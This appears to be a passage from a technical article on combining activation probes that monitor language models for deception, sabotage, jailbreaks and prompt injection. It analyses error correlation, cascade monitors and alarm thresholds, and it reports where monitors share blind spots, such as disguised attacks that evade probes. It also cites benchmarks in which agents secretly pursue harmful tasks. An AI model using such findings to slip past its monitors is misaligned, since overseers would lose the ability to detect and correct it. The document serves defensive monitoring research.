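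Steering experiments have produced even larger sets of orthogonal directions. A 2024 forum report described more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small language model of width 2,048, answer in code. The method started with one steering vector and searched for orthogonal vectors with nearly the same effect on activations eight layers later. The new vectors were about three times as long as the original, and those rescaled to the original length lost their effect.

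A single "code" direction is unlikely to be the whole explanation. These vectors might all have a small component along one such direction, but 800 orthogonal vectors can have a root-mean-square cosine of at most 0.035 with any single direction, which is only slightly above the 0.022 typical of random vectors at this width.

Hundreds of orthogonal steering vectors are not evidence of hundreds of useful probes, let alone of probes with unrelated errors, because steering and detection are different tests. A steering vector works if it affects later layers, even if the model's ordinary activations never vary along it. A probe needs ordinary activations to differ between the classes along its direction, whether or not later layers use that difference.

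Ying and colleagues found directions that did well on one test and poorly on the other. They added their truth directions to the activations of Llama-8B and measured the difference in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers to 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction combines several domain-specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the model's output. The effects were small, however, and might instead be due to steering with probe weights, since Sadeghi and Becker found that the best steering directions usually lie closer to the difference of means.

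## What averaging probes can and cannot gain

Averaging the scores of several probes reduces the errors they make independently but not the errors they share, so the gain depends on how correlated their errors are.

### The variance of an average

Suppose $k$ probes each have scores with a within-class variance of 1, and every pair has error correlation $\rho$. The variance of their mean is the sum of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, divided by $k^2$:

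$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{k + k(k-1)\rho}{k^2} = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}.$$

Adding probes shrinks the second term but not the first. If the correlations differ between pairs, the formula still holds with $\rho$ as their average.

An average of $n$ probes with unrelated errors would have variance $1/n$. Setting the two variances equal gives the *effective number* of probes,

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

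which for positive $\rho$ never exceeds $1/\rho$, however many probes one adds. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, introduced this kind of equivalence for experts who estimate the same quantity, and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?* draws the practical lesson that consulting many experts often does not pay. When Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, revisited the result, they too concluded that one more correlated expert usually adds very little. With $\rho = 0.5$, a second probe raises the effective number from 1 to 1.33, while an eleventh raises it from 1.82 to 1.83.

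If all the probes have the same separation $d'$, averaging leaves the gap between the class means unchanged and divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{k_{\text{eff}}}$, so the average has separation $d'\sqrt{k_{\text{eff}}}$. The table shows the results for ten probes that each have a separation of 2, assuming normally distributed scores. The last column gives the share of positives detected at a threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of negatives.

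| Error correlation | Effective number | Upper limit, $1/\rho$ | Separation | AUROC | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 1 | | 2.0 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.93 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.7 | 0.97 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 | 4.6 | 0.999 | 99% |

The deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues are closer to the top of this table than to the bottom. The six probes in their most similar group had an implied error correlation of about 0.80, so they are worth about 1.2 independent probes. The next group also had six probes, with a mean score correlation of 0.53. On the same assumptions, this implies an error correlation of about 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.1 independent probes.

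A plain average can also be worse than the best single probe if the probes differ in quality. Averaging a probe of separation 2 with one of separation 0.5 gives a separation of 1.77, even if their errors are unrelated. Weighting each score by its probe's separation would give 2.06. The scores also need a common scale, or the probe with the largest scores will dominate the average.

### Which correlation to use

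The $\rho$ in these formulas has to be the error correlation, not the total score correlation, which also includes the class difference that averaging preserves. For two probes with equal separation and a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the total score correlation is

$$r = \frac{\rho + d'^2/4}{1 + d'^2/4}.$$

Using $r$ in place of $\rho$ would make better probes appear more redundant. Ten probes with unrelated errors would have an effective number of 1.8 at a separation of 2, and 1.2 at a separation of 4, instead of 10.

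The raw cosine can also understate the error correlation. The earlier pair of probes that shared one strong direction had a raw cosine of 0.04, but their error correlation was 0.80 if the covariance in that example describes the scatter within each class. For ten such probes, using the cosine as $\rho$ would give an effective number of 7.4 instead of the correct 1.2.

The error correlation may also differ between classes. In *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, Tumer and Ghosh weight each class's correlation by how common the class is, because they study the overall error rate. A monitor that sees few positives could have a low weighted correlation even if its probes all miss the same positives, so the correlations for positives and negatives are worth reporting separately.

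### An average of linear probes is a linear probe

The variance formula seems to promise that an ensemble will become arbitrarily accurate if its members' errors are unrelated. But if all the probes read the same activation $x$, their average is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(w_i\cdot x + b_i) = \bar{w}\cdot x + \bar{b},$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average of the weight vectors and $\bar{b}$ is the average of the constants. This is a single linear probe. Whatever measure of performance one chooses, the average cannot beat the linear probe that does best by that measure on the whole population of inputs. The same is true of any weighted sum of the scores.

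This limits how weakly the errors of good probes can correlate. If the best linear probe has separation $D$ and each of the others has separation $d'$, then $d'\sqrt{k_{\text{eff}}}$ cannot exceed $D$, so

$$k_{\text{eff}} \leq \left(\frac{D}{d'}\right)^2.$$

The previous section's 20 probes have 91% accuracy, and the best linear probe has 95%. By this bound, the 20 probes together are equivalent to at most 1.5 independent probes.

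Commenters on Roger's post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, which reported the 20 orthogonal truth probes, debated whether averaging the probes would help. One expected an ensemble of the 20 to be substantially better than the best probe alone, because orthogonal probes should use roughly uncorrelated information. Someone replied that a linear ensemble of probes trained with logistic regression should never beat a single linear probe, because the optimiser would have found that combination if it were better. They therefore predicted little gain from averaging the 20 probes, and no improvement over a supervised probe. A further objection was that the ensemble will often do better on test data, because averaging cancels uncorrelated errors. Nobody in the thread reported running the experiment.

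The reply is right about the population, and the original expectation is wrong because orthogonal weights do not imply unrelated errors. But the remark about the optimiser applies less well to Roger's probes, because contrast-consistent search (CCS) doesn't use labels. It therefore doesn't optimise for accuracy, and a combination of its probes could be more accurate than each of them. Roger mentions in a footnote that combinations of two of the orthogonal probes were also highly accurate after their scale and constant were adjusted, but does not say whether they were better than the originals.

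Logistic regression doesn't directly maximise accuracy or AUROC, so if the scores are not bell-shaped, an average of probes can have a higher AUROC than the logistic probe with the lowest loss on the population.

### Why an average can do better on test data

The objection is also right, because researchers fit probes to samples rather than to the whole population. A fitted probe is the best probe plus an error that depends on the sample, and averaging probes fitted to separate samples reduces that error.

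In the earlier example, two difference-of-means probes were fitted on separate samples of 100 examples. Each had an AUROC of 0.88, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Ten such probes have an effective number of 1.66, and their average has an AUROC of 0.94, close to the best possible in that example. One probe fitted on all 1,000 examples does equally well, because the average of the mean differences from ten equal-sized samples is the mean difference of the pooled data.

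Tumer and Ghosh explain why a small effective number can go with a large improvement of this kind. They divide a classifier's error rate into the *Bayes error*, which no classifier can avoid because the classes overlap, and the *added error* from imperfect fitting. To a first approximation, averaging $N$ classifiers multiplies the added error by

$$\frac{1+\delta(N-1)}{N},$$

where $\delta$ is the average correlation between the classifiers' deviations from the true class probabilities. This has the same form as the variance formula, but $\delta$ leaves out the overlap between the classes, while the error correlation $\rho$ includes it. Two nearly perfect probes can therefore have unrelated fitting errors and still have a $\rho$ close to 1.

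With a threshold halfway between the class means, each probe in the example misclassifies 20.2% of inputs, the average of ten misclassifies 14.1%, and the best linear probe misclassifies 13.2%. Averaging cuts the gap to the best linear probe from 7.0 to 0.9 percentage points, but it cannot bring the error below 13.2%.

Methods that are more sensitive to the training sample gain more from averaging. In the same example, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) probes fitted on 1,000 examples each had an AUROC of 0.78 and an error correlation of 0.23, even though they used the true covariance. Averaging ten of them would raise the AUROC to about 0.91.

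#### Bagging

Researchers rarely have ten separate training sets, so *bagging* simulates them by resampling one. As Skurichina and Duin describe it, one draws a random sample with replacement from the training data, fits a classifier to it, repeats this many times, and combines the classifiers by majority vote. Many versions average the classifiers' scores instead.

Averaging the scores of difference-of-means probes fitted to resampled data gives almost no improvement over the original probe. The mean of a resampled class equals the original class mean on average, so the average of many such probes converges to the original probe. Bagging can help only if the fitted direction depends nonlinearly on the data, as it does in LDA with an estimated covariance matrix.

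*Bagging, Boosting and the Random Subspace Method for Linear Classifiers* found that bagging helps linear classifiers when the number of training examples is close to the number of coordinates. For activations of width 4,096, that is around 4,000 examples. At that size, the estimated covariance has some eigenvalues near zero, and inverting it greatly magnifies small sampling errors. The *random subspace method*, which fits each classifier to a random subset of the coordinates, also helped in this situation.

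#### Averaging as regularisation

A penalty on the weights also reduces this sensitivity, and several results show that it can have the same effect as an ensemble. In *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles*, LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2019) studied large ensembles of least-squares predictors, each fitted to a random subset of the examples and coordinates. They assumed normally distributed data and let the size of the problem grow without limit. With the best choice of subset size, the ensemble had the same expected error as ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared weights), which is the best linear predictor in this setting.

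The equivalence is easy to derive when the $p$ coordinates are uncorrelated and equally scaled, a case in *Randomization as Regularization* (2019). Each model uses $m$ coordinates chosen at random. A coordinate's weight does not depend on which others are in the model, so it equals its usual least-squares value in a fraction $m/p$ of the models and is zero in the rest. Averaging multiplies every weight by $m/p$. Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ divides every weight by $1+\lambda$, so the two agree when

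$$\lambda = \frac{p-m}{m}.$$

If each model uses a quarter of the coordinates, the penalty is 3. In this special case, where the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor. That leaves the ranking of the inputs and the AUROC unchanged, so the ensemble gains nothing as a detector. When the coordinates are correlated or have different variances, a penalty also changes the probe's direction, which can improve the AUROC.

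*Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (2023) shows that subsampling matches a ridge penalty in a wider range of cases. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for models that share their training data but use different random features. Averaging $E$ such models divides the variance from the choice of features by $E$, and as $E$ grows, the ensemble approaches a single ridge regression on the original inputs.

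A fair test of a probe ensemble should compare it with a single probe that uses all the training data and a tuned penalty. Beating a weakly regularised probe is much easier. Roger's CCS probes left a lot of room for improvement because they overfitted so badly that a constant guess sometimes had a lower test loss.

#### Changes in the inputs

The best linear probe on the training population may be far from the best on the inputs a monitor later receives. Suppose two coordinates have unrelated noise with variance 1 in each class. In training, the concept shifts the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1. The best probe has weights $(3, 1)$ and an AUROC of 0.987, while an equal average has 0.977. If the concept no longer shifts the first coordinate in deployment, the average has an AUROC of 0.69 and the probe that was best in training has 0.59.

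If the second shift disappears instead, the average does worse, with 0.93 against 0.98. Averaging helps when the cue with the most weight in training is the one that fails. On the new inputs too, some single linear probe does at least as well as the average, but identifying it requires labelled examples from that population.

### Combinations that escape the limit

The limit applies to weighted sums of linear scores from one activation. An ensemble can exceed it by combining the scores nonlinearly, using more than one activation, or using nonlinear probes.

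The maximum of several linear scores is not a linear function of the activation, and neither is a majority vote. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of deception and ten probes with unrelated noise. Each kind raises a different probe's score by four standard deviations and leaves the other nine unchanged. The average score has an AUROC of 0.81, because nine of the ten scores in it contain only noise. The maximum has an AUROC of about 0.98.

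When all the probes detect the same thing, averaging their scores is better than taking the median or maximum. For ten classifiers with unrelated, normally distributed errors, Tumer and Ghosh report that the mean reduces the variance to 0.10 of its original value, the median to 0.15 and the maximum to 0.34. Ten probes, each with a separation of 2, would then reach a combined separation of 6.3 with the mean, 5.1 with the median and 3.4 with the maximum. The median's advantage is that one wildly wrong classifier hardly affects it. The maximum is vulnerable to a single classifier that repeatedly gives high values.

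Converting each score to a probability before averaging is also nonlinear, but only slightly when the probabilities are all moderate. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) selects one probe instead of averaging. It trains several probes on the same data in different orders and predicts with the one whose probabilities have the largest total distance from one half. If that choice is made once for a whole dataset, the result is one of the original probes, so the probes' errors don't cancel.

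An average of probes from different layers is a linear probe on those layers' activations joined end to end. Three layers of width 4,096 give a vector of width 12,288, and the best linear probe on it is at least as good as the best one on any single layer. It is better only if the layers contain different linearly readable information, which is possible because each layer transforms its input nonlinearly. But neighbouring layers of the residual stream share most of their content, so their probes probably make many of the same errors.

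Layers can still complement each other when the best one depends on the input. Roger found that adding a distracting phrase to the end of GPT-J's prompt made CCS less accurate at the last layer. With the phrase added, CCS worked better eight layers earlier than at the last layer. *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* reports large gains from combining layers on some deception tasks where single-layer probes fail.

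Averaging a linear probe's scores over all tokens gives the same result as applying the probe to the mean activation, so the averaged score is still linear. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also tested nonlinear ways of combining tokens, including the maximum score, the maximum after averaging over a sliding window, and weighted averages whose weights depend on the activations. Taking the maximum can detect a single suspicious sentence in a long conversation, whereas taking the mean would dilute that sentence's score.

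An average of nonlinear probes, such as small neural networks, can outperform the best linear probe. For example, a small network still detected gender in word embeddings that Ravfogel and colleagues had edited, using information that no average of linear probes could have used.

*Different training data.* Averaging linear probes trained on different data still gives a linear probe, so the average cannot outperform the best linear probe on the population. It can come closer to that limit, because new examples reduce the fitting error and may cover kinds of input that the original data missed. If researchers can pool the data, a single regularised probe may capture the same benefit. An ensemble is more useful when they cannot, such as when different groups hold the data and share only their probes.

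### When forcing disagreement costs accuracy

Since identical probes add nothing, it is tempting to force the members of an ensemble to differ. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an identity that shows when this helps. Let $v_i$ be the members' predictions for one input, $\bar{v}$ their average and $y$ the correct value. Then

$$(\bar{v}-y)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (v_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (v_i-\bar{v})^2.$$

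An ensemble's squared error is its members' average squared error minus their *ambiguity*, the average squared difference between each member's prediction and the ensemble's. If the correct value is 1 and two probes predict 0.6 and 1.0, the ensemble predicts 0.8. The probes' average squared error is 0.08 and their ambiguity is 0.04, so the ensemble's squared error is 0.04.

This identity implies that an ensemble is never worse than its average member, but the ensemble may not beat its best member, which has no error in this example. The identity is therefore consistent with the limit on linear probes.

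More disagreement helps only if the ambiguity rises by more than the members' average error. Krogh and Vedelsby tested this on five small networks that learned a square wave from 200 examples, holding out a different part of the data for each network. When they held out 40 examples per network, the ensemble's error was the same as when they held out none. In other set-ups, the error sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Tumer and Ghosh likewise warn that giving each classifier less data can weaken it enough to cancel the gain from lower correlation.

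Forcing probe weights to be orthogonal is a particularly unreliable way to create useful disagreement, because it constrains the raw cosine and not the error correlation. In the previous section's two-coordinate example, the optimal probe had a separation of 1.67 and the only perpendicular probe had 0.47. Averaging their scores on a common scale lowers the separation to 1.33 and the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.83. The best weight for the perpendicular probe is zero, as it is for any probe added to the optimal one, by the ratio rule for error correlations.

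Averaging probes with uncorrelated errors would not exceed the limit either. Ten equally good probes with uncorrelated errors have an effective number of 10, so by the bound above each has a separation of at most $D/\sqrt{10}$. If the best linear probe has a separation of 3.29 and an AUROC of 0.99, each of the ten has an AUROC of at most 0.77, and their average at most 0.99.

An orthogonality constraint may still help when the original probe has overfitted, because later probes have to use directions to which it gave little weight. Averaging the probes then spreads the weight over more directions, much as a stronger penalty would. But probes fitted to the same examples also share sampling errors, so tuning the penalty on one unconstrained probe is a more direct way to reduce overfitting.

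## Ensembles of probes in model monitoring

A second language model can check everything users send to a deployed model, but it is expensive to run. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) estimates that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of inference. A probe avoids most of this cost because the deployed model has already computed the activations, which only need to be multiplied by the probe's weights. Ten probes take hardly more computation than one, so ensembles are attractive even when the gain is small.

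### How current systems combine monitors

In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons. They compared the probes with dedicated classifiers of several sizes. One probe scored every token, smoothed the scores with a moving average and took the highest smoothed value. It cost roughly 0.1% as much to run as the deployed model, and its performance fell between those of two classifiers that cost about 2% and 9%. These costs are illustrative, because the real ones depend on confidential details. Another probe used the mean activation of the whole prompt, which dilutes short dangerous passages, and did worse than the smallest classifier, which cost 0.6%.

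They then built a *cascade*, in which a cheap monitor decides which inputs an expensive one has to examine. Inputs that score below a threshold on the probe count as harmless, and a classifier as large as the deployed model judges the rest. If the probe forwards a fraction $f$ of harmless inputs, the cost is

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{probe}} + f\,C_{\text{classifier}}.$$

With $f$ at 9%, the cascade uses 9.1% as much compute as running the large classifier on every input. Cunningham and colleagues report reducing compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

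At some thresholds, the cascade did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The paper suggests that the two monitors have uncorrelated errors, but it does not measure the correlation. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of harmful inputs and 1% of benign ones, and the probe forwards 99% of harmful inputs and 10% of benign ones. If their errors are independent, the cascade flags 89.1% of harmful inputs and 0.1% of benign ones. If the probe forwards every benign input that the classifier wrongly flags, the cascade still flags 1% of benign inputs, so it saves money but prevents no false alarms. The reduction in false alarms therefore depends on how the probe scores the benign inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

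Google DeepMind uses a cascade with two thresholds. If a probe's score is very low or very high, the probe's classification stands; otherwise, a language model classifies the input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe alone had a test error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had 2.04%, measured as a weighted average that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash, and deferring 8% of inputs to a language model brought the error below that of either monitor alone. However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings compared.

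The probe and Flash make some different errors. On a set of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks disguised as narratives, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. These rates don't determine how often both miss the same attack, which could be anywhere from 0% to 20.7% of the disguised ones.

Kramár and colleagues also trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, but they kept the probe with the lowest validation error instead of averaging them. This lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, and by 0.3 for the median design. Averaging over starting points would improve linear probes very little. Carmichael (2026, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*) found that linear probes differing only in their starting point typically had scores with a correlation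 above 0.9, and 0.993 in GPT-2. Ten probes with an error correlation of 0.99 are equivalent to about 1.01 independent probes.

Other systems combine layers. According to *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 system by some of the researchers behind the Anthropic cascade, concatenates the activations of several layers, applies a linear probe to the result, and scores tokens as they arrive. As the previous section explained, the best such probe is at least as good on the whole population as any average of linear probes on the separate layers.

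Hollinsworth and colleagues trained averaged and joint probes on 152,980 transcripts labelled for whether the model states something it believes to be false. For the averaged probe, they fitted a linear probe at each of six layers, converted the six scores to probabilities and took the mean. One joint probe combines all six layers at every token and uses the mean and covariance of the result across tokens. The other is a small transformer applied to the same layers and tokens.

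The probes were tested on SHADE-Arena, where an agent works on a harmless task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. After each step, a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" was appended, and the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes" were compared. This adds a few tokens for the model to process at each step. The table gives the share of steps flagged once the secret task had begun, at a threshold that flags 1% of innocent steps.

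| Monitored model | Average of six linear probes | Joint covariance probe | Joint transformer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1% | 32.9% | 38.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7% | 3.2% | 9.0% |

The average did far worse than the joint probes on Kimi K3 and clearly better on Nemotron-3 Ultra. These results do not isolate the effect of averaging, because each averaged probe reads one token, while the joint probes read many and are nonlinear. Nemotron-3 Ultra flagged 22.4% of these steps when it monitored its own transcripts. All the probes use much less compute than such a monitor. On Kimi K3, the six linear probes have about 43,000 weights in total and the transformer probe has about 8 million.

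These studies' main results include detection rates and costs but not error correlations. They show that combining monitors can be worthwhile, but they don't show that the benefit comes from the monitors failing independently.

### Failures that many probes share

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, provide the best evidence that probes from different research groups can fail together. They tested eight published linear probes for truth, lying or deception, one of them in two versions, on Llama 3.3 70B. The test data included answers that the model gave while playing one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther.

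Most of the probes initially separated true from false answers with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, but the system prompt alone was enough to tell the answers apart, because the true ones all came from a default assistant and the false ones from a character. Von Klinski and colleagues then placed both true and false answers under the character's prompt.

They also tested whether the probes confuse truth with following instructions. In one example, the user asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, and the wrong answer, 11, appears in square ones. On such data, a probe would have an AUROC of 1 if it tracks truth and 0 if it tracks compliance.

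| What the probe was trained on | Both answers under the character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| The same kind of statements, in chat format | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.33 | 0.14 |
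| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Answers to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.66 | 0.96 |

Every probe except the last has an AUROC below 0.5 on the compliance test. The last probe is not a reliable truth detector either, as its AUROC was 0.20 on the original role-play data and 0 on a test involving a character's private beliefs.

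Averaging the nine probes would not help on the compliance test. If their scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the AUROCs correspond to an average separation of −1.31 standard deviations, where a negative value means that the probe ranks the classes the wrong way round. The average of nine standardised scores cannot have a variance above 1, so its AUROC would be at most 0.18, however correlated the probes' errors are. Lower correlations would make the ensemble worse, because averaging would remove more of the random noise and leave the reversed ranking.

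Changing the training data worked much better. von Klinski and colleagues trained another linear probe on simple statements plus examples with instructions to answer falsely. It had an AUROC of 0.98 when both answers were under the character's prompt and 1.00 on the compliance test. The second result is unsurprising because they designed the training data to separate truth from compliance, but the improvement on role-play follows less directly from that design. Other shared causes of failure probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the compliance test and two similar tests, yet its AUROC was only 0.17 when both answers were under the character's prompt.

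Another possible common cause is the model's confidence in its output. Carmichael trained linear probes to predict where a model's guess of the next token would be poor. In GPT-2, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the model's loss was 0.51. It fell to 0.29 after controlling for the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the activation vector. Across 14 models, these controls removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%).

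If probes for different properties all pick up confidence, their scores will correlate. Two probes whose scores each have a correlation of 0.7 with confidence, and nothing else in common, will have a correlation of 0.49 with each other. This is a hypothesis about safety probes. Carmichael's experiment used probes that predicted loss, which is closely tied to confidence, and the 60.3% is the reduction in a correlation with loss, not the share of the score that comes from confidence.

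von Klinski and colleagues' results suggest that lie detectors vary in this respect. In one of their tests, the context made false answers more probable than true ones. Two of the probes still had an AUROC of 1.00, while the one trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell to 0.40. Confidence is therefore a plausible source of shared errors for some lie detectors but not for all of them.

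### Alarm rules

A monitor that uses several probes needs a rule for turning their scores into one alarm. It can average the scores and apply a threshold, or it can give each probe its own threshold and combine the alarms. Under an *any-probe* rule, one alarm is enough. If each of $n$ probes has a false-alarm rate of $p$ and the alarms are independent, the combined rate is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $n$ probes each have a false-alarm rate of $p$ and their false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is $1-(1-p)^n$. For ten probes at 1% each, this combined rate is 9.6%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies the same formula to an agent that makes several attempts at one task, with a chance of a false alarm at each attempt. Without the independence assumption, the combined rate can be anywhere from $p$ to $np$. For the ten probes, that range is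 1% to 10%, with 1% being the rate if they always give the same answer.

The any-probe rule also reduces misses. If three independent probes each miss 30% of harmful inputs, all three will miss the same harmful input 2.7% of the time ($0.3^3 = 0.027$), compared with 30% for three identical probes. The table shows cases between these extremes, assuming normally distributed scores and the same error correlation for every pair of probes.

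| Error correlation | False alarms from any of ten probes | Misses by all of three probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 9.2% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 2.9% | 21% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 30% |

An error correlation of 0.5 leaves most of the extra false alarms in place but almost quadruples the joint misses. By the variance formula in the previous section, averaging the scores of ten probes with this correlation reduces variance as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones. Under the any-probe rule, the same ten probes produce as many false alarms as about seven independent probes.

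Requiring alarms from at least two of ten probes brings the false-alarm rate down to 0.4% if the probes are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the rate is 1.9%, which is higher than the 1% for identical probes. A developer who assumed independence would then get more than four times as many false alarms as planned.

Comparisons between rules should hold the total false-alarm rate fixed. To keep it at 1% with ten independent probes, each probe's rate must be lowered to 0.1%. If each probe has a separation of 2, the any-probe rule then detects 77% of harmful inputs, compared with 37% for one probe. Averaging the ten scores would detect nearly all of them. The any-probe rule makes more sense when different probes detect different kinds of harm.

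A single probe can accumulate false alarms in the same way as an any-probe rule if the monitor takes its highest score over all the tokens in a prompt, because each token is another chance for a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues' version of the moving-average probe had a false-alarm rate of 1.0% on short, ordinary coding prompts. The rate was 13.6% on similar requests padded with code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens, which is about the chance of at least one false alarm in 14 independent short prompts.

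### Why extreme scores matter most

AUROC compares the scores of all positive examples with those of all negative ones, but a monitor that must raise few false alarms flags only the highest scores. Two monitors with almost the same AUROC can therefore catch very different shares of the positives at a low false-alarm rate. On BashArena, another agent benchmark, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their covariance probe with a Claude Haiku 5.5 monitor on the same steps. The probe's AUROC was 0.980 and Haiku's was 0.976, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the probe flagged 73% of the sabotage steps and Haiku flagged 35%.

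Those thresholds came from the same data as the detection rates, which guarantees the intended false-alarm rate on that data but not in deployment. Gao instead set each threshold on separate benign cases and applied it unchanged to the test data. Each threshold was set so that, with 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate on new cases of the same kind would stay within the budget. The table gives results for a 5% budget. The text monitor uses only the visible input, the probe uses activations, and the third monitor combines the two.

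| Task | Monitor | AUROC | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Text | 0.940 | 38% |
| | Probe | 0.945 | 50% |
| | Combined | 0.957 | 64% |
| Upcoming refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61% |
| | Probe | 0.934 | 72% |
| | Combined | 0.935 | 72% |
| Successful prompt injections | Text | 0.786 | 5% |
| | Probe | 0.803 | 5% |
| | Combined | 0.799 | 3% |

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. On high-stakes requests, adding text to the probe raised the AUROC by only 0.012 but allowed the combination to detect another 14% of the positive cases. On the other two tasks, the combination did no better than the probe alone at this threshold.

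A second probe for prompt injections had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts but detected none of the 38 cases that contained a successful injection. If its scores had followed normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.92 would have meant detecting about 64% of attempts at a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao measured detection over cases of up to ten attempts, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The threshold was the second-highest score among 100 benign calibration cases, so two unusual benign cases were enough to make it too high for the probe to detect any of the 38 cases.

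Gao did not measure correlations between monitors, but the same reasoning applies to them. Two probes can have a low error correlation over all benign inputs and still give false alarms on the same few. Suppose ten probes have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful inputs raise every score by 3, and one benign input in a hundred, perhaps a lecture on computer security, raises every score by 5. The error correlation on benign inputs is then only 0.20, so the effective number of probes is 3.6.

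| Monitor | AUROC | Detected at 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One probe | 0.974 | 2% |
| Average of ten | 0.990 | almost none |

Keeping false alarms at 0.5% requires a threshold of about 5, which excludes half of the lectures. A single probe's noise occasionally lifts a harmful input's score above that threshold. The ensemble ranks inputs better overall, but averaging removes the noise, so the harmful inputs' scores stay close to 3 and the monitor misses them all.

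The probability that two probes give a false alarm together also depends on more than their correlation. If two probes have normally distributed scores, an error correlation of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 1% each, one gives a false alarm in 13% of the cases where the other does. In the lecture example, the share is 91%, even though the correlation is only 0.20.

### Measuring the independence of a set of probes

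The first step is to decide what counts as one case, such as a request or a conversation, and to give each case one final score per probe. Taking any maximum or average over tokens should come before computing the correlation, because it can change which cases score highest. The benign cases should resemble the traffic the monitor will receive, and none of the cases should come from the probes' training data.

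The next step is to calculate the average error correlation separately for benign and harmful cases. If five probes have an average correlation of 0.3 on benign cases and 0.6 on harmful ones, the effective number of probes is 2.3 for benign cases and 1.5 for harmful ones, so their misses overlap more than their false alarms do. Several hundred cases of each class are desirable, because correlations from small samples are noisy. Related cases, such as several attempts at one task, should count as a group when estimating the uncertainty in the correlations.

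If probe scores are much more correlated over the whole mixture of benign traffic than within each source, the probes share a response to the type of text, as in the earlier example of prose and code. Regressing each score on output confidence and prompt length, then correlating the residuals, can identify other common causes.

Evaluators need to count joint errors separately at the thresholds they intend to use. Among 10,000 benign cases, two probes with a 1% false-alarm rate each give about 100 false alarms. They would share about one of these if their errors were independent, 13 if their scores were normally distributed with an error correlation of 0.5, and all 100 if the probes were identical. Among 500 harmful cases, three probes that each miss 30% would all miss about 14 of the same cases if their errors were independent and 150 if the probes were identical.

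Setting the thresholds takes more benign data than one might expect. According to the rule that Gao uses, certifying a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ with 95% confidence requires at least

$$m \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

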